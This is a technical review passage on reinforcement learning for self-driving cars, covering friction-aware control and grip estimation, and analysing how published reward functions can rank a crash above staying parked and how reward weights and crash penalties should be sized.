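Selvaraj and colleagues compared the learned controller with a conventional cruise control and a cooperative one that also uses the leader's acceleration. In one test, the cars drove at 20 m/s over a 32-metre patch with μ = 0.35 under the left-hand wheels. The learned controller kept the headway in the desired range of 1.25 to 1.35 seconds for 97% of the time, compared with 32% for the other two. In a second test, the leader braked suddenly from 15 to 7 m/s on a road with a patch of μ = 0.55, and the learned controller stayed in the desired range for 55% of the time. In a third, the car joined a slow queue on a dry road. While speeds were changing, the learned controller held the desired headway for half the time, compared with 4% for the other two.

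These figures are good evidence that the software learned to keep the headway it was rewarded for. They are weaker evidence that it drove better, because the conventional controllers mostly missed the target by leaving more space, which is reasonable on a slippery road. The results for slip, which the table gives as a root mean square (lower is better), are also mixed.

| Test | Learned | Conventional | Cooperative |
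|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery patch | 0.0028 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 |
| Sudden braking | 0.0071 | 0.0581 | 0.0594 |
| Queue on a dry road | 0.0202 | 0.0100 | 0.0115 |

The researchers write that their controller is substantially more stable than the others in every scenario, but the advantage is clear only under sudden braking. Even there, the cause is uncertain. The learned controller can't request more than 2 m/s² of braking, which needs a μ of only 0.2, so it could hardly lose its grip on either patch. If the conventional controllers could brake harder, that alone might explain their greater slip.

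Selvaraj and colleagues also retrained the controller without the leader's acceleration, and the highest reward it reached fell from 0.76 to 0.71. They report no such test for friction, so their results don't show how much access to μ helped the controller.

### Keeping the braking distance within sensor range

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo (2025) uses friction to decide how fast a car may drive in bad weather. Designers normally specify the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate, often as an area on a map, and the car must stop or hand over to a person when those conditions aren't met. Guo argues that slowing down is often better, because a passenger may be unable to take over and a car parked at the roadside can obstruct traffic. But without a calculation of the risk, the car may slow down too much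 or too little.

The thesis proposes always keeping the braking distance shorter than the distance at which the car's cameras can detect an obstacle. This is the sight-distance rule with the camera's range as D. It turns the limit on where the car may drive into a limit on speed that changes with the weather.

Guo built the rule in three steps. He generated images of rain, fog, darkness and other conditions in CARLA and measured how far away different detection programs could recognise objects. He then simulated braking on different slopes and surfaces. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to train software to adjust the car's speed. The reward encourages higher speeds when conditions are safe and penalises collisions caused by driving too fast.

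Guo reports that detection programs trained on extreme weather performed significantly better than general ones, and that including predicted braking distances improved safety margins and efficiency. Better detection can raise the safe speed as well as prevent crashes. At μ = 0.5, extending the clear view from 50 to 100 metres raises the highest safe speed from 71 to 104 km/h.

The rule is sound physics, but the evidence for its benefits comes from simulation, and those benefits depend on knowing both distances. An average detection distance isn't enough, because the car may detect some obstacles at much shorter distances. The comparison must also include the distance the car covers before the brakes act.

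### Building the grip limit into the actions

Selvaraj and colleagues penalise slip, while Wang and colleagues prevent the car from executing commands that need more grip than is available. Wang and colleagues study racing, where the fastest lap requires driving close to the friction limit in every corner. The reward at each step is the car's speed along the track in metres per second, with a 100-point penalty for leaving the track or driving the wrong way. The versions used for comparison also have a 100-point penalty for exceeding the friction limit.

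In the new method, *action mapping*, the learned software outputs one command for driving or braking and one for steering. Before training, the researchers used a model of the car to calculate the strongest command that stays within the friction circle for every combination of 200 speeds, 200 steering angles and 200 ratios of driving to steering. During the drive, the program looks up the limit for the current speed and steering angle and, if the command exceeds it, scales down both parts in proportion until they fit. In two corners, for instance, the software's command was full throttle when turning already took nearly all the grip, and the mapping reduced the throttle.

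Wang and colleagues tested this with two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO. They also tried a *safety layer*, a separate neural network that learns to correct unsafe commands. They trained each version ten times on an 860-metre track with five corners.

| Algorithm | How it handles the grip limit | Best lap | Average number of episodes ended by exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Penalty | 47.28 s | 252 |
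| TD3 | Safety layer | 44.26 s | 123 |
| TD3 | Action mapping | 36.94 s | 0 |
| PPO | Penalty | 39.67 s | 304 |
| PPO | Safety layer | 39.54 s | 135 |
| PPO | Action mapping | 37.76 s | 0 |

The zeros are expected because the mapping and the simulator use the same car model and the same value of μ. The lap times are more informative, since they suggest that a hard limit can make a car faster. Wang and colleagues explain that a penalty discourages the software from approaching the limit, so it brakes more than it needs to. With the mapping, it can request too much grip without a penalty and still receive all that is available.

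Most of that punishment comes from ending the episode. At 20 m/s, the car earns 20 points every hundredth of a second, so it recovers a 100-point penalty in a twentieth of a second. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the driving it misses after a violation would be worth about 2,000 points. The 22% improvement for TD3 also overstates how much a penalty slows the car in general. PPO improved by only 5%, so much of TD3's slowness probably came from how that algorithm learned.

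The mapping makes it easy to change the grip limit. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 1.15 to 1.0 without retraining, the car cornered more slowly on the hardest part of a second track and stayed within the new limit. But they warn that with a much lower limit, the car may fail to complete a lap without further training.

This is partly because a car needs more distance to slow down for a corner when grip is low. Slowing from 30 to 15 m/s takes 30 metres at μ = 1.15, 34 metres at 1.0 and 172 metres at 0.2. Software that learned to brake 30 metres before the corner would arrive far too fast on ice. The mapping would prevent the tyres from exceeding their limit, but the car would still run off the road because it couldn't turn sharply enough. Even with a grip limit on its actions, the software therefore still has to choose a suitable speed well in advance.

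### Why a speed reward learned on dry roads misleads on ice

*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* leaves out grip, as is typical of highway driving research. In it, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a car to avoid crashes, keep to a desired speed, and limit acceleration and lane changes on a straight three-lane freeway. Its only inputs were the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and they assumed that the rules governing the vehicles' movement stayed fixed.

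A policy trained this way can't distinguish a dry road from an icy one, because the same positions and speeds lead to the same action. Suppose it has learned on dry roads that 25 m/s (90 km/h) is safe with 60 metres of clear road ahead. At μ = 0.8, the car can stop in 52 metres. At μ = 0.2, it would still be travelling at 75 km/h when it hit a stationary obstacle 60 metres away. A safe speed would be 52 km/h, but the policy never lost reward in training for driving faster than that, and the speed term rewards every extra metre per second.

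The safety terms don't necessarily correct this, because their thresholds can also be set for dry roads. A car closing at 20 m/s, two seconds from a collision, must brake at 5 m/s², which requires a μ of at least 0.51. Packed snow provides less, so a penalty that starts at two seconds comes too late there. The formal safe-distance rule has the same weakness if its values stay fixed, because Intel's suggested minimum braking of 4 m/s² is impossible when μ is below 0.41.

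Adding μ to the observations doesn't help if μ stays constant during training, because the software can't learn how it should affect driving. If μ varies but the software can't observe it, the car has to drive the same way on all roads. If only one drive in twenty is icy, the time saved on the other nineteen may then outweigh the extra crashes in the reward.

If grip varies and the software can observe it, a reward for progress with a large enough crash penalty can teach the car to slow down on ice, even without a friction term. Driving fast on ice causes more crashes, which lower the return. But this only works if the simulated traffic sometimes forces the car to brake hard. On an empty, straight road, driving at full speed earns the full reward whether the road is icy or dry.

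The reward can also account for friction directly by increasing with speed only up to the limit that friction and sight distance allow. The car then has no incentive to exceed that limit, even if dangerous situations are rare in training. However, an error in the estimated friction causes an error in the target speed.

### Estimating grip before the car brakes

In simulation, the program can supply μ. A real car must estimate it, because ordinary sensors don't measure it directly and specialised ones are expensive and hard to fit. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) divides the estimation methods into two groups. Some infer friction from its causes, using cameras, lasers or microphones to recognise water, ice or the type of surface. Others infer it from its effects on the car, such as wheel slip and acceleration.

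Cameras and lasers can examine the road ahead, but they generally give only coarse estimates of friction. They may distinguish snow from asphalt but not a μ of 0.2 from one of 0.3. Methods based on the car's response tend to be more accurate because they reflect the contact between tyre and road. But they apply only to the road under the wheels, and gentle driving gives little information about the limit. For example, braking at 1 m/s² without sliding shows only that μ is at least 0.1. Some methods try to predict the limit from how slip increases under light braking, but they rely on tyre models whose parameters change with conditions.

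Oeltjen and colleagues avoid tyre models by comparing the car's commanded and measured motion. When the two diverge, their method treats this as a loss of grip and calculates μ from the acceleration at that moment. On a one-tenth-scale car, the method distinguished two surfaces, and its estimates closely matched separate measurements of friction. This is useful in racing, where cars often reach the limit of grip anyway, but a road car would have to lose grip before the method could estimate μ.

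*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) lets the learning software choose the friction value, μ, for a simulated car that drifts, deliberately sliding its rear wheels through a bend. The software corrects an initial guess for μ, and a separate controller uses the result to calculate how to steer and accelerate. Because the reward depends on how well the car follows its path, the software learns whichever value makes the controller work best. That value may also compensate for other errors in the model, so it isn't necessarily a good estimate of the road's friction or a reliable basis for calculating stopping distance.

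Even full braking doesn't give a perfectly repeatable value of μ. Karyotakis and colleagues used the same car for each set of tests and grouped their measurements by surface, tyre and starting speed, but the highest and lowest values in each group still differed by up to 0.09. They then calculated how fast a car would hit a stationary obstacle if it assumed the average friction and braked at the last possible moment, but the real friction was at the bottom of the measured range. From 60 km/h, it would hit the obstacle at 11 km/h on wet asphalt, where the range was 0.07 wide, and at 14 km/h on the basalt, even though the range there was only 0.02 wide.

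The researchers describe this as the lowest uncertainty a safety system can expect, and a car that hasn't yet braked will have a less certain estimate. The car also has to predict the friction further along the road. Emergency braking systems commonly assume that this will equal the latest estimate, but on packed snow the researchers found two areas with different grip at the same test site. With one type of winter tyre, μ averaged 0.42 in the first area and 0.33 in the second at about 55 km/h. A car that planned its stop using the first value but braked in the second area would still be travelling at 25 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

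Road authorities could help by supplying friction measurements to cars. In 2020, Bullas and colleagues reviewed the published research for Highways England, which managed England's motorways and main roads. They found no automated vehicle that used existing surveys of skid resistance, and no evidence that any system allowed for changes in friction when calculating headways or braking times, though they couldn't include manufacturers' confidential work. Existing surveys are also limited because the survey machines don't reproduce how a modern car brakes with anti-lock brakes. The reviewers suggest combining measurements from many cars, which could warn a driver or a program about a slippery stretch before the car reaches it.

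Until better estimates are available, the designer has to decide how cautious to be. Suppose a car has 50 metres of clear view and estimates μ at 0.3, but the true value could be as low as 0.2. If it uses the estimate, it can drive at 57 km/h. If it uses the lower value, it must slow to 47 km/h, which adds 13 seconds to every kilometre. But if it drives at 57 km/h and the lower value is correct, it will hit an obstacle at the edge of its view at 33 km/h.

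## When a reward function prefers a crash to staying parked

A crash penalty can teach a car to slow down on ice only if the penalty is large enough, and a designer can check its size before training. The designer adds up the rewards for three drives: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing, so the totals should follow the same order.

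Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher total to the drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked. The other two ranked the crash last, but still favoured driving over staying parked even when the car crashed far more often than a drunk teenager would.

### Eight checks

The sum is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues applied to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. By their own account, they chose ten of the papers arbitrarily for close study. In the 2023 journal version, failing any of the first five checks means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. An earlier version also treated missing outcomes as a warning.

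| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly contain hints, and 2 more arguably do |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward tolerates more risk than people do | All 9 rewards |
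| 4. Loopholes | The trained car has a bad habit that earns it reward | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no effect on the total | All 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until training worked | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 papers |

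Hints can backfire even when they sound sensible. A penalty for changing lanes discourages weaving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers in the close study contained hints, and none of the eight separated them from the real objective or discussed whether they were safe. The racing game by Jaritz and colleagues had the subtle loophole, where the reward function rewarded the car for staying in the middle of the track, so it missed the best line.

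The second and third checks bear most directly on how much safety a car will give up for speed.

### A crash that outscores a parked car

The full CARLA reward by Dosovitskiy and colleagues also penalises damage and leaving the lane:

R = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each Δ is the change since the previous step. The letters stand for progress along the route in metres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage (c), and the share of the car that overlaps the pavement (s) or the oncoming lane (o). Knox and colleagues treat damage as a number from 0 to 1.

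Suppose the route is a kilometre long. The car reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully into the oncoming lane at the halfway point and wrecks itself. Its total is

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 501.

A parked car scores 0, and a successful drive scores 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. A drive that is certain to end in a crash scores half as much as a perfect one, which is still far more than staying parked. Wrecking the car loses as many points as falling 0.02 mm short on the route. The damage term would have to be about 25 million times larger for staying parked to score higher.

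The table gives the undiscounted totals for all nine rewards. An asterisk marks a figure that differs from the printed one because the printed one doesn't follow from the study's formula.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Jaritz and colleagues, 2018 (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
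| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min and colleagues, 2019 | 667* | 0 | 1,354* |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342* | −120 | −31.4 |

The tenth reward, by Huegle and colleagues, dropped out because their simulated cars apparently couldn't collide.

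Knox and colleagues had to assume a route length for several papers, usually a kilometre, but most of their conclusions hardly depend on it. With the reward by Min and colleagues, the car earns back its 10-point crash penalty after about 7 metres at full speed. Discounting doesn't fix the seven rewards either. The car collects its points before the crash, so discounting shrinks the penalty more than it shrinks the points. The racing game is a special case because nobody gets hurt in it, and Knox and colleagues say real-world standards shouldn't apply there.

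### Indifference points

The last two rewards in the table put the three drives in the right order, so the remaining question is how much risk they accept. If p is the chance that the car arrives and 1 − p the chance that it crashes halfway, driving and staying parked have equal value when

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash.

The value of p that solves this is the *indifference point*. If the car's real chance of arriving is any higher, the reward favours driving.

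Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross or turn at busy intersections. It lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for getting through. Knox and colleagues assume that a turn covers 20 metres and takes 4 seconds, and that a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. That gives

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

The reward thus favours attempting the turn even if one attempt in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 turns per crash. If each turn is 20 metres long and the crashed attempt counts as half a turn, the car drives 0.11 km per collision.

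This figure is sensitive to how long the car is allowed to wait. Where buildings or parked vehicles blocked the view, the time limit was 60 seconds, so a car that never moved lost 3 points. The indifference point then falls to 0.65, or one collision every 47 metres. The longer limit, presumably meant to let the car wait, therefore allowed it to crash more often before staying parked scored better. Discounting has a smaller effect. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 applied to every step and the original time limit, the indifference point rises to 0.87, or one collision every 140 metres.

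For LeTS-Drive, the car that drives through crowds, the study's printed arithmetic contains a slip. It gives −515.71 as the return for the crash and 0.9617 as the indifference point, but the first figure doesn't lead to the second. The collision penalty is 1,000(v² + 0.5), and the car averages 40 metres in 29.6 seconds, or 1.35 m/s. The penalty is then 2,326 points, and the time and acceleration penalties bring the return to −2,342. From that,

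p = (−120 + 2,342)/(−31.4 + 2,342) = 0.962,

which matches the printed result and gives 1.02 km per collision. The printed return is exactly what the formula yields at zero speed, so the v² term must have gone missing from that line. Taken at face value, it would give p = 0.82 and 0.2 km per collision. The journal version repeats the slip, but the conclusion rests on the correct figure.

LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine, and it tolerates one collision per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit, which works out to about one crash per 2,000 km for those drivers. The estimate assumes that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of that age would crash about once every 75,000 km.

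The comparison per kilometre is a little unfair to these two papers. An average American kilometre is mostly open road, while a kilometre in the intersection task contains fifty turns across traffic and one in the LeTS-Drive task runs through crowds at walking pace. Still, the crash rates are very high per attempt, at one in six turns for the intersection task and one in 26 trips of 40 metres for LeTS-Drive.

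### How large the penalty has to be

The same reasoning can be run backwards, from an acceptable crash rate to the penalty it requires. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores S, and the car earns its points evenly along the way. The designer is willing to accept one crash in every N trip lengths. Over that distance the car earns S·N points and loses the crash penalty P once, so driving and staying parked are equal when

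P = S·N.

A car that crashes more often than this loses more than it earns, so staying parked scores higher. The crash-halfway test sets N to one half. Half a trip earns S/2, so a reward function fails the test when its crash penalty is smaller than S/2.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, quote two human crash rates that could serve as a standard. Human drivers have one police-reported crash every 800,000 km across the United States, and one crash every 24,800 km on the harder streets of San Francisco. The table applies the rule to three of the rewards that failed, treating each kilometre as one trip.

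| Reward | Points per km | Points lost in a crash | Break-even distance per crash | Penalty for 24,800 km | Penalty for 800,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 1,003 | 2 | 2 m | 25 million | 800 million |
| Min and colleagues | 1,354 | 10 | 7 m | 34 million | 1.1 billion |
| Liang and colleagues | 36,000 | 1,100 | 31 m | 890 million | 29 billion |

The 1,100 points include 1,000 for spending a second in the oncoming lane. Only the ratio of penalty to points per kilometre matters, because dividing the whole reward by a million wouldn't change which behaviour it favours. In these three papers the ratio is too small by a factor of 800,000 to 400 million, depending on the paper and the standard.

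If a parked car loses I points, for example through a time penalty, each of them acts as an extra point for driving, and for large N the rule becomes roughly

P = (S + I)·N.

For the intersection reward, S is 0.8 and I is 1. At 20 metres a trip, 800,000 km is 40 million trips, so the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to 72 million.

Human crash rates are a rough standard. Police reports omit many minor bumps that a simulator would count, and a single crash penalty is the same for a scratched door and a death. A designer might also want the car to be safer than human drivers. None of these caveats accounts for a gap of six to eight orders of magnitude.

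### Driving fast against driving slowly

A car in traffic more often has to choose between driving fast and driving slowly than between driving and staying parked. Here the discount factor matters too. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step when it drives fast and 0.5 when it drives slowly. Slow driving is perfectly safe. Fast driving carries a risk h of crashing at each step, and a crash ends the drive and loses 1 point. With γ = 0.99, driving slowly forever is worth

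0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

The value V of driving fast forever satisfies

V = (1 − h)(1 + 0.99V) − h.

Setting V to 50 gives h = 0.5/51.5, or 0.97%. Fast driving scores better at any crash risk per step below that. With ten steps a second, a car at the break-even point would crash about every ten seconds on average, yet score as highly as one that never crashes.

As in highway-env, nearly all of the deterrent against crashing comes from losing the reward the car would have earned by continuing to drive. For a crash penalty of P, the break-even risk is 0.5/(50.5 + P), so raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the break-even risk only from 0.97% to 0.83%.

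| Crash penalty | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.97% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.47% | 0.33% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

When the crash penalty is small, the discount factor determines how much risk is acceptable under the reward, although designers seldom choose it with safety in mind. Two teams could train on the same reward with different discount factors and get cars that take quite different levels of risk. The acceptable risk is roughly independent of the discount factor only when the penalty is large.

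### When an early crash pays

Penalties can also push a car towards crashing, which is why the Farama Foundation bans negative rewards in highway-env. The incentive to crash arises when the car's expected future point losses exceed the crash penalty.

If the car loses c points per step and can't make progress for the next n steps, the discounted loss is

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

which never exceeds c/(1 − γ). A crash penalty above that limit removes the incentive altogether. The table applies this to three of the rewards in the Knox study.

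| Reward | Time penalty | Crash penalty | Wait that loses as much as a crash, undiscounted | The same, with the paper's discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 per second | 10 | 10 s | 11 s |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.05 per second | 10 | 200 s | never |
| LeTS-Drive | 1 per second | at least 500 | 500 s | 500 s |

Chen and colleagues trained a car to get through a roundabout within 50 seconds. If a broken-down lorry blocked the entrance the whole time, waiting would lose 50 points and driving into the lorry would lose about 10, so the reward function favours the crash. This fault stays hidden in ordinary traffic, because a car that waits 20 seconds for a gap loses 20 points and then earns over 1,200 by driving on. It appears only when the car has no good option, which is when passengers most need it to behave sensibly.

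A designer can look for such situations before training. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, uses a model checker, a program that explores the states a formal model of the car and its surroundings can reach. It can help establish whether a collision-free route to the goal exists. However, in Gu's earlier experiments, the computing time for an exhaustive search for safe actions rose exponentially with the length of the drive.

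### When the car learns not to move

The obvious objection to a crash penalty of 800 million points is that the car would never leave its parking space. It drives badly at the start of training. If it crashes every 100 metres and earns 1,000 points per kilometre, it would lose about 8 billion points per kilometre on average. Staying parked is then the right choice, but a parked car gains no experience from which to improve.

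A reward can fail the check for reasons other than a large collision penalty. The reward by Wang and colleagues fails in one direction or the other, depending on an assumption about the car's target speed. In the Knox study, a parked car scores −3,711 because it keeps a target speed of 60 km/h and loses points for missing it. But the car can lower that target by a fixed percentage at each decision. If each reduction is 10%, a parked car's target soon falls close to zero, and the car loses only about 150 points while still earning 7.5 safety points a second. At the six-minute time limit it has about 2,100 points, nearly four times as many as a successful drive. Knox and colleagues expected that different assumptions wouldn't change their qualitative results, but this one does, although the reward still fails the check.

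A car can also get stuck temporarily. *Act to Reason* (2021) describes a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway. It learned to slow down or stop in heavy traffic, but then sometimes stayed on the ramp after the traffic started moving again. The reward function penalized this, so the average score dropped suddenly, around the 200th and 900th training episodes for one version of the car. The training method chooses actions partly at random, which eventually got the car moving.

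Knox and colleagues give two replies to the objection. The designer can start with a car that already drives reasonably well, for instance one that has learned by imitation, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the second case, the early penalties are only an aid to learning, and the final reward reflects what the designer wants.

Under the S·N rule, driving scores better than staying parked only if the crash penalty is smaller than the points the car earns between crashes. At 1,000 points per kilometre, that limit is 100 points for a car that crashes every 100 metres, 10,000 for one that crashes every 10 km, and 800 million for one that crashes every 800,000 km. So at every level of skill, some penalty can discourage crashes and still leave driving worthwhile. But the penalty has to double about 23 times in step with the car's measured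 crash rate, and if a designer raises it too early, staying parked will again score better than driving.

Measuring the rate at the upper end takes a lot of driving, which simulators can now supply. The 1.6 billion km that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated would contain about 2,000 crashes at the American human rate. Sisask and colleagues note that the same system, Gigaflow, went more than 3 million simulated km between collisions or departures from the road. With an 800-million-point penalty, a car that good would lose only about 270 points per km on average while earning 1,000, so it would keep driving.

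The range of the reward values may be a harder problem. If a crash counts as −1, a metre of progress is worth about a billionth of a point. A learning algorithm estimates returns with some error, and an error far too small to matter for a crash could hide everything the car gains by driving. The arithmetic in the reply is sound, but the schedule is unproven as a training method. Knox and colleagues didn't try it themselves and list a demonstration as future work.

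### Rewards published since the study

Gu observed in 2024 that research on autonomous driving lacked an automatic way to validate reward functions. Researchers still have to calculate by hand whether a reward function scores a crash above staying parked, and the results for four newer functions are mixed.

Sisask and colleagues (2026) give the car 0.25 points for each waypoint and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) points for a collision at speed v, in m/s. The software receives C as an input, and C varies at random between 0 and 1 during training so that the simulated traffic includes both cautious and reckless drivers. This resembles a rising penalty in that one network learns from both lenient and strict versions. In testing, the researchers set C to 1. At 10 m/s, with waypoints 50 metres apart, a car that crashes after four of eight waypoints scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the crash ranks below staying parked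 if the small bonuses for lane position are left out. But the car earns 5 points per kilometre and loses 2 in a crash, so driving still scores better than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 400 metres. Lowering that break-even point to the crash rate of American human drivers would require a penalty of 4 million points.

In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), a car loses 1 + v points for a collision at v m/s and 10 points for taking too long to make progress. When the drive ends, it also gains 0.01 points per metre covered and a quarter of its route completion rate. Counting only these end-of-drive terms, a car that crashes at 8 m/s halfway along a 1 km route scores −3.9 if the completion rate is a fraction and 8.5 if it is a percentage. Both scores are higher than the −10 for a car that never moves. Even a crash straight after setting off scores higher than standing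 still if the impact is slower than 9 m/s.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) overwrites the total reward with a penalty when the car collides. If "total" means the whole drive, this fixes the problem, because the car loses the points it earned before the crash. Any penalty lower than a parked car's score then ranks crashing below staying parked, though the penalty still has to be large to strongly discourage risky driving. If "total" means only the total for that step, the car keeps its earlier points, and a drive that ends in a crash can still score higher than staying parked.

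In Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), cars gain 1 point for reaching a goal within nine seconds and lose 0.75 for each collision, but they can carry on after a crash. A car that hits something once and still arrives in time scores 0.25, more than it would by staying parked. Even if every crash stopped the car from arriving, driving would score higher on average than staying parked whenever the crash risk was below 57%.

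The cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained were much safer than that. In 10,000 traffic scenes they hadn't seen before, an average of 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 99.8% reached their goals. That is still a collision for every 34 minutes of driving at best, which is nowhere near human standards, but it is a tiny fraction of what the reward allows. An indifference point therefore doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. These cars could nearly always avoid a collision and still reach the goal, so even a weak penalty was enough. The weakness matters in scenes where a car can stay safe only by giving up the trip.

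## How designers choose the weights

Besides the crash penalty, a designer has to set a weight for every other term in a weighted sum. The weights alone aren't enough to tell which term matters most.

### Units, scale and frequency

Suppose a car earns 1 point per step at full speed and loses 100 points for a collision. If each step lasts one second, a collision cancels the reward from 100 seconds of driving. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, it cancels the reward from only 10 seconds, although the weights have not changed. A designer can avoid this by multiplying the speed term by the length of the step.

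Think2Drive, a driving program from 2024, shows how little printed weights reveal on their own. Its code isn't public, so Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues rebuilt it in *CaRL* (2025) and inferred some of the missing settings. Their version gives speed a weight of 1, distance travelled 1, deviation from the route 2, and steering 0.5. The weights for speed and deviation can't be compared directly, because the speed term divides the error in m/s by 7.5 and the deviation term divides the error in metres by 8. Driving 1 m/s too slowly therefore loses 0.13 points per step, and driving 1 metre off the route loses 0.25. Judging whether that balance is right requires knowing how bad each of those errors is, which can't be worked out from the weights.

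The collision term is even harder to interpret. A collision incurs a single penalty of 1 point plus the car's speed in m/s. At a target speed of 10 m/s, the car earns 1 point for its speed and 1 for the metre it covers in each 0.1-second step, or 20 points a second. A collision at that speed loses it 11 points, about what it earns in half a second, so the main deterrent is again the end of the episode.

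Rescaling a single term changes which behaviour scores best. Take a car that earns k points per second for each m/s of speed and loses 0.625 times the square of its lateral acceleration. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, its reward per second is

kv − 0.625(v²/50)²,

which is highest at v = 10 × ∛k.

| Speed term | k | Best speed in the bend | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in m/s | 1 | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 2.0 m/s² |
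| Speed in km/h | 3.6 | 15.3 m/s (55 km/h) | 4.7 m/s² |
| Eight times the first | 8 | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 8.0 m/s² |

If a designer switches the speed unit from m/s to km/h without adjusting the weight, the car corners more than twice as hard. With k = 8, the speed that maximises the reward is just above the highest speed at which the tyres can grip with a friction coefficient of 0.8.

Putting every term on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary driving may use only a small part of that scale. The 2020 car-following study by Zhu and colleagues gave safety, efficiency and comfort equal weights, yet jerk at the human average changed the reward by less than a thousandth of a point. Designers can learn more by working out the exchange rates between terms. If a hard brake loses b points and each second of delay loses c, avoiding the hard brake gives a better score as long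 as it adds less than b/c seconds of delay. A designer can judge whether that trade-off is sensible.

### Trial and error

Most designers choose weights by trial and error rather than by calculating exchange rates. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched how the car drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

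Tuning the weights by trial and error is quick to start and catches obvious faults, such as a car that drives in circles, but the final weights may suit only the test conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the car for longer after settling on a reward, so the final policy may exploit a flaw in the reward that the shorter runs didn't reveal. Tuning also biases comparisons between learning algorithms, since the weights favour whichever algorithm the designer used while adjusting them.

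They consider trial and error appropriate when a designer is tuning hints kept separate from the real objective, or when a designer watches a trained car and realises that the objective left something out. Changing the objective only because the algorithm learns better that way makes the problem easier without making the car's behaviour more desirable.

Jaeger and colleagues showed that a reward can work in one training set-up and fail in another. Roach, a CARLA driving program from 2021, earns reward by matching a speed, position and heading that hand-written rules calculate. The researchers trained it with two *mini-batch* sizes, meaning the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the policy. They measured CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Roach scored 34 with a mini-batch of 256 but 2 with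 a mini-batch of 1,024. The score was lower with the larger mini-batch because on many routes the car had learned to stand still, which earned a high reward for position and heading.

Even with the smaller mini-batch, some cars learned to wait at green lights. A car stopped at a red light is at exactly the required speed, so it earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and green for short ones, so a car that ignored the green could soon earn that reward again. Most cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still approached them unusually slowly.

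### Putting a price on everything

If every term in the reward is in dollars, the designer can add them up without weights. Knox and colleagues suggested this approach but knew of no driving reward that used it. Pathare and colleagues have since priced electricity and the driver's time in euros in a truck study, but they set the penalty for a collision at only €1,000.

The designer lists the outcomes of a drive, finds a price for each and adds up the prices. Governments publish many of these prices because they use them to decide whether a new road is worth building. One of them, the *value of a statistical life*, is used to price small reductions in the risk of death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, puts it at $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025.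 At the 2024 value, reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $137.

The department values travel time as a percentage of hourly income. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal figure for local personal trips as $21.80 per person per hour, in 2024 dollars. Since 2024 is also the base year that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) recommends for all costs and benefits, the matching value of a life is $13.7 million:

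13,700,000 / 21.80 ≈ 628,000 hours.

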